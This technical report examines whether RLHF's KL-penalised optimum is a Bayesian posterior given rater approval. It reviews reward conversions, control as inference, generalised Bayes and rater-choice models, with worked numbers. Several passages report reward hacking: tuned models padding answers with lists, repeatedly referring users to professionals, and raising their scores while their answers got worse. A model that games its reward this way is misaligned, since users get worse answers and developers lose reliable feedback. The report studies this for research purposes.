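The result needs the independence assumption because separate reward models give only the probability of each verdict, not how often the verdicts occur together. The assumption applies to a fixed prompt and answer, so helpful answers can still be more harmful on average than unhelpful ones. The negative correlation that Han and colleagues report between their heart and safety scores therefore does not contradict the assumption.

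Differences between raters could violate the independence assumption. Suppose half of the raters are lenient and approve an answer on each property with probability 0.9, while the other half are strict and approve it with probability 0.1. Each reward model correctly predicts 50% approval, and the product is 0.25. But if the same rater judges both properties, the chance that both are approved is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41. The verdicts would be independent if a separately drawn rater judged each property, so whether addition works as a logical "and" depends on which setup the developer has in mind.

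Wang and colleagues compared the sum of converted rewards with weighted sums of raw scores, using the weights that performed best. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the base model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The converted sum did better when they tuned a model by reinforcement learning, and also when they drew up to 191 answers from the base model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Selecting among finished answers does not train the language model, so more stable training cannot explain the second gain. That gain supports the idea that the converted sum is a better measure of whether an answer does well on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

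### The experiments with a single reward

The evidence on optimizing one property at a time is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public dialogue datasets, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They fitted a reward model with 220 million parameters to half of each dataset. They used the other half to tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated the runs with different strengths of KL penalty.

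For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". No stock reply works for helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the base model, scored them, and trained two small predictors to estimate the mean and spread of the scores. Assuming a normal distribution, they took the 85th percentile as the reference. Because this reference is a score and not a text, the approval event is that an answer is preferred to an imagined one with that score. They recommend the 85th percentile because it represents a good answer that the model can still reach. They leave the choice of reference to the developer, and the posterior depends on that choice.

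The converted reward led to higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the base model, whether the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human votes or a PaLM 2 model prompted to compare answers. For helpfulness, an answer won under the larger reward model if it beat the 85th percentile of the base model's answers, which is close to the event that the converted reward targets. That could favour the conversion, but the researchers report similar results with other thresholds, and the PaLM 2 judge compared each answer with a random one from the base model.

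The conversion also reduced reward hacking. Models tuned on the raw helpfulness score increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and models tuned on the raw harmlessness score kept telling users to consult a therapist, a doctor or a lawyer. Both habits were much less common with the converted reward. At similar distances from the base model, the converted reward also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores, as the shape of log σ would suggest. The function is almost a straight line below the reference, so improving a poor answer increases the converted reward nearly as much as the raw one. It levels off towards zero above the reference, so raising the score further adds little.

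Neither half of the conversion improved the results on its own. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same constant. Applying log σ without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward.

These results show that the conversion is useful, but are weak evidence that the tuned model represents the belief described by the theorem. In the helpfulness runs with the converted reward, the penalty strength ranged from about 0.02 to 0.14. The target was therefore the base model's distribution multiplied by the approval probability raised to a power between 7 and 49, which is far from a single application of Bayes' rule. A reward that levels off might also help for reasons unrelated to conditioning.

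### Later tests and rival conversions

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid conversion against other remedies for reward hacking and got a less favourable result. They tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples, then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare its answers with those of the starting model. After adjustment for length, the model tuned on the raw reward won only 0.1% of comparisons. The log-sigmoid conversion raised this to 47.6%, which prevented a collapse but left the tuned model no better than the starting model. During training, its score kept rising while its win rate fell.

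Their own method reached 70.8%. It uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, which is the probability of beating the reference, not its logarithm. They attribute its success to the training algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic unstable. A reward between 0 and 1 avoids this, whereas log σ cannot exceed 0 but has no lower limit. Consistent with this explanation, their method had less effect under an algorithm without a critic. There, Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models they tested, ended with a slightly higher win rate on the raw reward (0.84) than on the bounded one (0.81).

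The comparison is a limited test of Wang and colleagues' proposal. Fu and colleagues set the KL penalty at 0.005, about a quarter of the weakest value in the original helpfulness runs, which leaves more room for reward hacking. They also found that predicted preferences above about 0.8 stopped tracking the judge's verdicts. Converting a mistaken score correctly still yields a mistaken probability, so this kind of failure does not refute the theorem. The comparison does undermine the argument from performance, because its most successful reward does not follow from Bayes' rule.

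Which of the three rewards to use depends on the developer's aim. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) classifies ordinary RLHF as maximising a transformed win rate, where the transformation is the log-odds. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that a developer who wants to maximise the win rate against the base model minus a KL penalty should use the win rate itself as the reward. Only the logarithm of the probability yields a posterior. The next table shows each reward's effect at β = 1. The two middle columns give the factor by which tuning changes an answer's relative probability when p, its chance of beating the reference, rises.

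| Reward | p rises from 0.01 to 0.1 | p rises from 0.99 to 0.999 | "Sydney", with "Canberra" as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(p/(1 − p)), the raw reward | 11.0 | 10.1 | 0.609 |
| log p, the converted reward | 10.0 | 1.01 | 0.483 |
| p, the win rate | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.449 |

For each training prompt, Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 answers from the base model and replaced an answer's score with the share of those 100 that it outscored. Only the order of the scores then matters, so the method needs no fixed reference and is unaffected by the scores' scale or additive constant. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than training on the raw reward. On a summarisation task, it matched the best existing methods. Like the results of Fu and colleagues, these suggest that a bounded reward helps whether or not it corresponds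 to conditioning on a verdict.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took a similar curve from economists' models of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction. Their reward is a steep straight line below a threshold and, in the version that worked best, grows like a logarithm above it. They applied it to a harmlessness score and added an unchanged helpfulness score. Excluding ties, the resulting model beat one tuned on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Their threshold was zero for every prompt, although Wang and colleagues consider any such fixed reference meaningless. The method still worked in this case, without any account of what event the model was supposed to be conditioned on.

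## The view that the reward is a weight or a goal, not a probability

Maura-Rivero and colleagues improved a model without naming any event on which its texts were conditioned. A critic of the approval reading can treat this as the normal case. In one version of the criticism, exp(r/β) is only a weight by which training multiplies a text's probability, and it doesn't represent a verdict. In another, the reward expresses a goal, and the tuned model chooses texts that serve it. Critics of both kinds accept the formula for π* but deny that the 0.609 for "Sydney" is a belief about an approved text.

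### The optimality variable

Korbak and colleagues took their derivation from control as inference, which researchers developed for problems such as controlling a robot. At each step t the robot is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward that is never above zero. The framework, which Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial, adds a yes-or-no variable O_t to every step and stipulates that

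P(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

The value 1 is supposed to mean that the robot acted optimally at that step. If we assume that every O_t equals 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each sequence of states and actions by the exponential of its total reward. Planning then becomes a matter of inferring what the robot probably did, given that it acted optimally. When the actions are tokens and the sequence is an answer, the same calculation gives π* at β = 1.

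The stipulation makes the variable's name misleading, because an action with a reward of −1 counts as "optimal" with probability 0.37 even if a better action is available.

Taking the optimality variable literally can lead to bad choices. In a forum comment on Levine's tutorial, Korbak points out that an agent that reasons this way is too optimistic, because it assumes that it will reach the best next state, however unlikely that is. Suppose that a safe option has a reward of −1, and a gamble has a reward of 0 or −4 with equal chances. The gamble averages −2, so the safe option is better. But exp(−1) is 0.37, while the average of exp(0) and exp(−4) is 0.51. If the two options were equally probable beforehand, conditioning on optimality gives the gamble a probability of 58%, and a 98% chance of having paid off if it was chosen. According to Korbak, the rest of the tutorial deals with this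 problem.

A language model that writes an answer on its own avoids the difficulty because its tokens alone determine the finished text. The difficulty returns when the model queries a search engine or talks with a user, because conditioning on a good outcome would then raise the probability of lucky search results as well as of good queries.

### An event for every reward

The trick behind the optimality variable works for almost any reward. Let M be the highest reward that any answer to the prompt can get. Imagine a coin for each answer that lands heads with probability exp((r(x,y) − M)/β). The exponent is never positive, so this is a legitimate probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given heads is proportional to

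π0(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − M)/β).

The factor exp(−M/β) is the same for every answer and cancels, which leaves π* exactly. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so any reward that gives each one a finite value has a maximum.

Suppose a developer dislikes long words and sets the reward to minus the number of letters. "Sydney" gets −6 and "Canberra" gets −8. At β = 1, the imaginary coin always lands heads for "Sydney" and lands heads 13.5% of the time for "Canberra". Tuning raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.831, which is the correct credence that the text reads "Sydney", given heads. Nobody would conclude from this that the tuned model has learned about an event in the world.

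Rewards for correct answers are a more realistic example of the same thing. Suppose that a program gives 1 for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and that the base model is right 20% of the time. Tuning at β = 1 raises this to 40%. Conditioning on the obvious event, that the solution is correct, would give 100%. Conditioning gives 40% if the event is instead a coin landing heads, where the coin always lands heads for correct solutions and does so 37% of the time for wrong ones.

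So a proof that π* is a posterior for some event shows almost nothing about raters. The proof by Korbak and colleagues is still valid, but the approval reading depends on the premise that exp(r/β) tracks the probability of a verdict. A defender can accept this and point to Wang and colleagues, who defined their event, beating a particular reference text, before they tuned anything. Raters can decide whether that event has occurred, so its probabilities could turn out to be wrong, which is impossible for the imaginary coin because its probabilities are right by construction.

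### Updating beliefs without a likelihood

Another response is to give up the event and keep the belief. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a general framework for this in 2016, usually called *generalised Bayesian updating*. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a likelihood, and a statistician who wants to know the median income in a town may not have one. She can instead choose a loss that measures how badly a candidate value θ fits each observation, such as the distance between them, and update by

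new belief in θ ∝ prior belief in θ · exp(−w · total loss of θ).

The positive number w controls how quickly the data outweigh the prior. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and w is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. Losses add up, so updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once, as a belief update should. The new belief is also the distribution that minimises expected loss plus 1/w times the KL divergence from the prior. If the reward is the negative loss and β is 1/w, this is the RLHF objective.

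Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes π* as a generalised Bayes update in which exp(r/β) is a "pseudo-likelihood". This applies to rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks of correctness, and the main condition is that the reward has an upper bound. Fan also proves that a developer can target π* by ordinary training on samples from the base model, with each sample weighted in proportion to exp(r/β). In 1,000 draws from the base model, about 600 are "Canberra", with a weight of 1 each, and 400 are "Sydney", with a weight of 2.333 each. The weighted totals are 600 and 933, so "Sydney" has 60.9% of the sum. Keeping only the answers that raters approved gave the same percentage earlier, but weighting requires only a number for each answer, not a verdict on it.

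The way developers use β supports describing the reward as a weight. With the votes and the base model unchanged, the tuned probability of "Sydney" is 0.505 at β = 2, 0.609 at β = 1, 0.784 at β = 0.5 and 0.9997 at β = 0.1. Developers pick the value that gives the model they like best. Someone working out which clerk wrote the letter in green ink can't choose how far the evidence should move her, because that depends on how likely each clerk was to use green ink.

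However, generalised Bayes gives the belief reading less support than it seems to. The statistician is unsure of the town's median income because she has seen only some of the data, but a text has no comparable unknown value. Once the developers have fixed the reward model, anyone can compute that "Sydney" scores higher than "Canberra", so a belief about which answer scores best should give "Sydney" a probability of 1. If 0.609 is a belief, it must be about something still uncertain once the scores are known, such as which text somebody wrote. A pseudo-likelihood does not connect the score to that question, though a rater's verdict could.

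### When the update is literally Bayesian

In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) argues that the distributions before and after a KL-penalised update must both come from a single joint distribution for the update to be an actual posterior and not merely look like one.

Applied to RLHF, this means that there is one distribution P(y, z | x) over texts y and values of some signal z. The base model gives the probability of a text before anyone knows the signal, so π0(y|x) = P(y|x). The tuned distribution gives it afterwards, so π*(y|x) = P(y|x,z). The formula for π* and the definition of conditional probability then yield

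r(x,y)/β − log Z(x) = log [π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)] = log [P(y,z|x) / (P(y|x) · P(z|x))].

The last expression is the *pointwise mutual information* between the text and the signal. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. A positive value means the signal makes the text more probable. For "Sydney" it is 0.420, the logarithm of 0.609/0.4, and for "Canberra" it is −0.427. Ortega concludes that in the literal case the reward term must equal this quantity, apart from a constant for each prompt that neither votes nor posteriors can determine.

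Pointwise mutual information is symmetric. In the example, learning of the approval makes "Sydney" 0.609/0.4 = 1.52 times as probable, and learning that the text is "Sydney" makes approval 0.7/0.46 = 1.52 times as probable. Ortega shows that the rewards for the two directions constrain each other if one wants a single consistent account of value, whichever variable one learns first. A developer who picks a reward for updating the probabilities of texts therefore also constrains how texts predict the signal. On the approval reading, the reward has to serve as a forecast of raters' verdicts on single texts, and anyone with access to the raters can check that forecast.

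Reading a reward as a log-likelihood restricts what it can express. In the theory of rational choice that economists take from Savage, an agent's wants are independent of its beliefs, and it may value anything. In Ortega's literal case, payoffs are information about the signal. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.5 to the score of every polite answer because her company wants a polite product. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds of a polite answer against an impolite one by 1.65. The result is still a posterior given raters' approval only if the ratio of raters' approval rates for polite and impolite answers is also 1.65 times what the old scores implied.

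Ortega presents this as a boundary case based on deliberately strong assumptions, and calls the results of relaxing them "posterior-like". He does not argue that RLHF falls outside the boundary. Whether it does depends on the signal, and one can use the joint distribution to check a proposed signal.

### A test that uses the approval rate

Suppose that the signal is a rater's verdict and that raters approve a fraction a of the answers that the base model gives to a prompt. Every answer is either approved or disapproved, so the base model has to be a mixture of the two groups:

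π0(y|x) = a · π*(y|x) + (1 − a) · π−(y|x),

where π− is the distribution of disapproved answers. No probability is negative, so the first term on the right can never be larger than the left-hand side. Dividing by π0(y|x) gives the test:

a · π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ≤ 1 for every answer y.

The expression on the left is Bayes' rule solved for the probability that a rater approves y, so it cannot exceed 1. The Australian example, with an approval rate of 0.46, is consistent with this limit.

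| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Approved answers (46% of the total) | 0.391 | 0.609 |
| Disapproved answers (54% of the total) | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Implied approval probability | 0.300 | 0.700 |

Suppose the developers ask raters about single answers, and the raters approve 80% of what the base model writes. For "Sydney", the test gives 0.8 × 1.52 = 1.22. Raters would have to approve it 122% of the time, so the tuned distribution cannot be the base model conditioned on approval. For conditioning to give "Sydney" a probability of 0.609, raters could approve at most 0.4/0.609, or 66%, of the base model's answers.

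A single answer is enough to fail the test, and the test becomes harder to pass as tuning moves the model further from the base model. If tuning makes some answer a thousand times as probable, raters can approve at most 0.1% of the base model's answers. The KL divergence, which is the average of log(π*/π0) over tuned answers, gives a similar limit. This logarithm never exceeds log(1/a), so the approval rate a can be at most exp(−KL). With a divergence of 5, raters can approve at most about one in 148 of the base model's answers.

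If "approved" means "preferred to another answer drawn at random from the base model", the approval rate is one half by symmetry, counting ties as half a win. Conditioning on a single such approval can therefore at most double the probability of any answer, so the divergence from the base model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693. A developer whose ideal tuned distribution is further from the base model than that is not conditioning on this event, whatever the shape of the reward.

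Passing the test proves much less. The imaginary coin passes because nobody has measured how often it lands heads, so its inventor can make the rate as low as necessary. A defender of the approval reading can also respond to a failure by proposing stronger evidence. At β = 0.1, the tuned distribution in the example is what one would believe after ten raters had independently approved the same answer, if each approves "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30%. Only about 1.1% of the base model's answers would get all ten approvals, well below the test's 40% limit. This response is legitimate if there is an independent reason to assume ten raters, but if the number was chosen to match β, the ten approvals are invented, like the coin.

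### Choosing a text

The objection so far does not explain what the weight is for. In reinforcement learning, the usual answer is that it helps the model act well. The disagreement appeared in the comments under Korbak's forum post on the Bayesian view. He had written that reinforcement learning goes wrong by treating a language model as a *policy*, a rule for picking the best action, when it should be a *generative model* that captures a range of outputs. Even if one text were the best, he argued, nobody would want a model that produced only that text.

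A commenter whom another participant, Robert Kirk, calls Paul replied that a model should usually pick the output that looks best given its beliefs, and so give the same output every time, because the best action is not random. For example, a doctor who is 60% confident that a patient has one disease and 40% confident of another, and who can treat only one, should treat the first. If she chose at random in proportion to her beliefs, she would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time instead of 60%.

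Paul added that if a user wants ten different answers, the developers should build that into the reward, for example by asking for a solution on the assumption that the earlier attempts failed. He thought staying close to the original distribution was "more of a hack". He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up, so that training does not drive the model towards texts that the reward model misjudges. On this account, the 0.609 for "Sydney" reflects how far the developers let the optimisation go.

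A decision-maker who wants approval should look at the probability of approval given the text, which is 0.7 for "Sydney" and 0.3 for "Canberra". The tuned distribution gives the probability of the text given approval, which also depends on how likely the base model was to produce the text. If the base model had given "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the tuned probabilities would be 0.794 and 0.206. "Canberra" would then be the more likely text among approved answers, even though these raters would still be more likely to approve "Sydney".

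A decision-maker can also have a reason to randomise without any belief about approved texts. Ortega notes that economists can interpret the KL penalty as a cost of processing information. The agent departs from its default behaviour until a further departure would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. In the Australian example at β = 1, moving from a 60.9% chance of "Sydney" to certainty would add 0.331 to the expected reward and 0.828 to the penalty. The agent stays at 60.9% because that maximises the expected reward minus the penalty.

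Another commenter defended conditioning, and thought it very important that RLHF correspond to some conditional of the original model. Paul probably expected that people would one day give good feedback even on a task as hard as telling the truth. For someone who doubts this, staying close to existing data is an important protection against bad feedback. And if the model's purpose is to predict the world, the penalty is not a hack, because it allows us to interpret the feedback as selecting a conditional distribution.

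Korbak replied to Paul that if human writing already reflects much of what people want, alignment splits into learning the distribution of human text and learning how to adjust it, and the adjustment is easier. The reward model has to be accurate only for texts that resemble human ones, not for every string of tokens.

Kirk pressed the objection with the example of models that query a search engine or hold a dialogue with a person. The model's next step should then depend on the response it gets, and he thought that developers in these settings do want an optimal policy. He expected future systems to work over many such steps. Korbak granted much of this. He answered that one can treat the policy as a separate distribution for each situation, and that each is likely to collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably the desired result in reinforcement learning. He thought that the disagreement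 was mostly philosophical and depended on whether one wants a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a distribution over texts. Staying close to the original distribution may be useful to a decision-maker only as a means, but closeness to human knowledge and reasoning might be valuable in itself for a conversational "oracle" that people consult for knowledge and common sense.

Kirk was not persuaded. A collapse onto a bad text is plainly harmful, but he saw no harm in a collapse onto the best one, and thought that anyone who values diversity should include it in the objective. He regarded the KL penalty as an aid to optimisation. He thought it was an empirical question whether people had wanted the Bayesian posterior all along or merely found it useful for current models. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote to their paper that only the single best output may matter in translation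 or summarisation.

Korbak's answer makes the dispute depend on the developer's purpose, which weakens the approval reading as a description. The formula for π* is the same whether she wants an oracle or an agent, so if her purpose determines whether 0.609 is a belief, the formula alone cannot establish that it is one. Defenders of the conditioning view can still say that the formula permits their interpretation, and that a developer who wants a predictor should choose the reward and β so that the interpretation holds.

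### Steering text and predicting it

Opponents of RLHF in the same forum debates described the difference as steering versus predicting. A model trained for reward learns to prefer certain directions for a text and picks words that lead there. A model trained to predict text together with its ratings learns what highly rated writing looks like. The steering model should remove any variation that might lower its score, while the predicting model should preserve the variety of the writing it learned from.

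In an invented example, a base model asked for a speech writes a safe one 50% of the time, one with a successful joke 25% of the time and one with a failed joke 25% of the time. Raters approve these at rates of 60%, 90% and 10%. Conditioning on one approval changes the probabilities of the three speeches to 54.5%, 40.9% and 4.5%, whereas a model that maximises approval tells the successful joke every time. The tuned distribution can lie anywhere between these two results. If the reward is the log-probability of approval, β = 1 gives the conditioned percentages, and β = 0.1 already gives the successful joke a probability of about 97%. As the penalty weakens, the ideal distribution therefore moves gradually from conditioning on approval towards maximising it.

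Those who prefer prediction think it is safer. A developer can condition on a rating that people regularly achieve, and the model will then imitate people who achieve it. A model that seeks the highest possible rating is more likely to find texts that exploit raters' mistakes. But this advantage shrinks as the developer asks for higher ratings, because an extreme rating may be due to a rater's error under either method. Which method does worse at a given level of reward depends on how ratings and real quality vary together.

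Some participants went further and argued that a tuned model's probabilities are no longer probabilities of anything and instead measure how good a continuation is. The formula does not support this either. With the base model that gave "Canberra" 0.9, the tuned model still gives "Canberra" almost four times the probability of "Sydney", although the reward is higher for "Sydney". Recovering the reward's ranking requires dividing the tuned probabilities by the base model's.

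People can also confuse the objective used to train a network with what the network itself pursues. Developers know the objective, which is prediction error for a base model and reward minus a penalty for a tuned one, but they can't tell from it whether the finished network has goals. The view that the reward is a goal is therefore strongest as a claim about what developers are training for. As a claim about the network's inner workings, it needs the same kind of evidence as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis does.

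### Votes as signs of utility

If the tuned model is a chooser, its reward should measure how good an outcome is, which economists call *utility*. This fits Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats votes as noisy comparisons of fixed utilities. The probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) then describes the noise in the votes. The scores estimate utility, and exp(r) on its own is not a probability.

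The utility reading and the approval reading lead to different choices of β when raters become more careful. Suppose new instructions halve the noise while the raters' utilities stay the same. The log-odds double from 0.847 to 1.695, and "Sydney" now gets 84% of the votes. If the developer keeps β = 1, the tuned probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.609 to 0.784. On the approval reading, with exp(r) proportional to the chance of approval, this rise is correct because approval is now stronger evidence about which text received it. On the utility reading, the rise is a mistake because people want "Sydney" exactly as much as before, and the developer should double β to keep the same balance between utility and closeness to the base model.

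The utility reading also has a problem, because it assumes that the noise is equally large for every pair of answers. Raters who see "Canberra" next to the misspelling "Canbera" might choose the correct spelling 99% of the time, which is a score difference of 4.6. If the scores measured utility, one missing letter would matter to raters more than five times as much as the choice between two cities. A more natural explanation is that a spelling mistake is easy to spot and people agree about it. The approval reading only needs the 4.6 to summarize how people vote on that pair, which it does accurately. Someone who treats the reward as a goal has to explain why a model should give so much weight to one letter.

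## Which approval event would produce the tuned distribution

The approval reading requires a verdict that raters could give with probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)) for a given text. Preferring the text to a fixed reference doesn't meet this requirement, and the imaginary coin meets it only because its inventor chose the probabilities. Other events need only drafts from the base model and choices by raters, and at β = 1 some of them give "Sydney" a probability of exactly 0.609.

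### Beating one random draft

Raters usually compare two answers that the same fine-tuned model wrote. The most natural event is therefore that a draft from the base model beats a second, random draft. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x, win) = 2 · π0(y|x) · E[σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))],

where the average runs over opponents y' from the base model. The factor of 2 comes from dividing by the overall chance of winning, which is one half because drafts and opponents have the same distribution.

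"Sydney" is compared with "Canberra" 60% of the time and wins 70% of those comparisons. It is compared with another "Sydney" 40% of the time and wins half of those, so its overall chance of winning is 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.42 for "Canberra". The posterior for "Sydney" is 2 × 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.496, well below 0.609.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) derives a general formula that includes this one. The paper studies what happens when people pick their favourite outputs of a generative model and the next model is trained on those picks. If developers collected votes on random pairs of drafts and fine-tuned the base model on the winners, their target would be 0.496. With the same votes, the target of RLHF at β = 1 is 0.609, so π* is not the distribution of winning texts in the voting data.

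### A contest in which the winner stays on

A small change to the contest makes it produce the tuned distribution. The winner of each comparison stays, the base model writes a new challenger, and another rater compares the two. When "Canberra" is the current winner, "Sydney" replaces it with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and when "Sydney" is the current winner, "Canberra" replaces it with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. In the long run, the two replacements must happen equally often, so "Sydney" is the current winner 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 60.9%, of the time.

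The result is general. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, any two texts satisfy

π*(y|x) · π0(y'|x) · σ(r(x,y') − r(x,y)) = π*(y'|x) · π0(y|x) · σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))

at β = 1. The left side is the rate at which y' replaces y, and the right side is the rate of the reverse change. The approval event is that a draft chosen at random from a long series turns out to be the one holding the place at the end. Before the verdicts are known, the draft's distribution is π0, and the posterior approaches π* as the series gets longer.

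This derivation was done for this report, but the idea of using people inside a sampling algorithm is older. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe experiments from 2007 in which Sanborn and Griffiths had people accept or reject each item an algorithm proposed. The sequence of accepted items showed which items those people favoured.

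After one contest, "Sydney" holds the place with probability 0.496, which is its chance of beating one random draft. This probability rises to 0.548 after two contests, 0.599 after five and 0.608 after ten. The repetition also explains why π* contains the odds of a preference, which Wang and colleagues objected to. A text has to win the place and then keep it, so its chance of winning and its chance of losing both matter.

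Raters' votes could therefore provide the event that the approval reading requires, if they follow the Bradley-Terry formula and each vote is independent of the earlier ones. However, only one draft in a series of N remains at the end, so the verdict can raise a text's probability at most N-fold, and heavy tuning would require a very long series.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a related process as a training method. Given a current text y, the process draws a replacement y' with probability proportional to π0(y'|x) times the exponential of a preference measure, which can be the log-odds that people prefer y' to y. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the score of y cancels, and a single step from any starting text gives π* at β = 1. The process also settles into a stable distribution when preferences are cyclic, with most people preferring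 A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single reward can represent. They show that two steps capture most of the effect when preferences depart only mildly from what a single reward can represent.

### Picking one text from a large pool

Raters can also choose among many texts at once. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose an option with probability equal to its share of the total strength on offer:

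P(rater picks y from a set A) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,z)), summed over all z in A.

*Luce's choice rule* is the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options. With more options, it requires the ratio between any two options' probabilities to stay the same regardless of what the other options are. If raters prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra" by 7 to 3, the rule requires them to pick Sydney and Canberra in that same ratio when choosing from a list of fifty cities.

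Suppose that the base model writes K texts and a rater picks one by this rule. Ferbach and colleagues show that the picked text has the distribution

π0(y|x) · E[K · exp(r(x,y)) / (exp(r(x,y)) + Σ exp(r(x,yᵢ)))],

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 texts. As K grows, the average strength in the pool approaches Z(x), the average strength of base-model texts. The expression then approaches π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y))/Z(x), which is π* at β = 1.

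| Texts in the pool | "Sydney", if the rater follows Luce's rule | "Sydney", if the rater always picks the top-scoring text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 0.587 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| No limit | 0.609 | 1.000 |

The last column shows *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the probability of returning y as the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the chance that all of them score lower. For "Sydney" this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. A perfectly consistent rater would therefore push the model towards certainty as n grows, and the pool leads to π* only if raters' choices are as random as Luce's rule requires.

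A program can imitate that randomness by drawing n answers and selecting one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As n grows, the distribution of the selected answer approaches π* with β = λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most log(1 + c²/n), where c is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) across base-model answers divided by its mean. In the Australian example with ten draws and λ = 1, this bound is 0.018 and the actual divergence is about 0.001. The paper presents 1/n as the true rate of convergence, but here the divergence falls about a hundredfold, not tenfold, when n grows from 10 to 100.

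A smaller λ requires a larger pool, because the program can select a high-scoring answer only if the base model has produced it. At very small λ, if the top answer has a base probability of one in a million, the pool needs more than a million draws. A human rater can't choose λ the way a program can. A rater who follows Luce's rule and votes 7 to 3 on the pair has λ = 1.

In practice, people sometimes choose from small pools. Ferbach and colleagues describe how users of the image generator Midjourney choose one of four pictures to enlarge for each prompt, and how a public dataset, JourneyDB, collects those choices. Choosing one of four can at most quadruple an output's probability, so it cannot reproduce the distribution of a heavily tuned model.

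A more serious problem is that the pool contains repeated answers. Suppose it holds six copies of "Canberra" and four of "Sydney". Luce's rule treats every copy as a separate option, so it gives "Sydney" a probability of (4 × 7) / (4 × 7 + 6 × 3) = 0.609. A person would probably notice that there are only two answers and choose "Sydney" with probability 0.7, however many copies there were. The base model's prior affects the pick only through the number of copies, so a rater who ignores copies also removes the prior. Long answers are rarely identical, but many make the same point in different words. The contest in which the winner stays on avoids this problem because the rater never sees more than two texts.

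### Matching a rater's own choice

Another event gives π* exactly, without a large pool or a long series. The base model writes a draft. Separately, a rater who has not seen the draft picks a favourite from all candidate texts by Luce's rule. The approval event is that the two are the same text. Since the draft and the pick are independent,

P(y | x, match) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)),

which is π* at β = 1. If the only candidates are the two cities, the rater picks "Sydney" 70% of the time, and "Sydney" again accounts for 0.28/0.46, or 60.9%, of matches.

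Under this event, the approval rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in the earlier calculations are the rates at which raters would have chosen each text themselves. The theory comes from Dumoulin and colleagues, who assume that a rater has an *implicit preference distribution* over texts and votes on pairs in proportion to it. They prove that, under this assumption, exp(r) for a perfectly fitted reward model is proportional to the rater's implicit distribution. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons between numbers, a small network recovered a two-peaked distribution that they had built into the votes. The simulated raters followed Luce's rule by design, so the result shows that the fitting works but doesn't show that people choose this way. Dumoulin and colleagues write that which assumption is correct is "essentially an empirical question".

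For whole answers, a match would almost never happen. A model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can write roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and no rater could read them all. The calculation is still valid, but nobody could observe the event. A test is possible for questions with short answers. Researchers could show raters a list of twenty cities and check whether the raters pick "Sydney" and "Canberra" in the ratio that their pairwise votes imply.

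### β as a number of raters

All these events give π* at β = 1. A smaller β requires a stronger event, such as k raters each picking a text independently and all the picks matching the draft. For a given text, the probability of this is proportional to exp(r(x,y))^k = exp(k · r(x,y)), so conditioning on it gives π* with β = 1/k. At β = 0.1, ten raters have all made the same pick, and the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.9997. Similarly, if a challenger in the contest replaces the current text only when k raters all prefer it, the long-run result is π* with β = 1/k.

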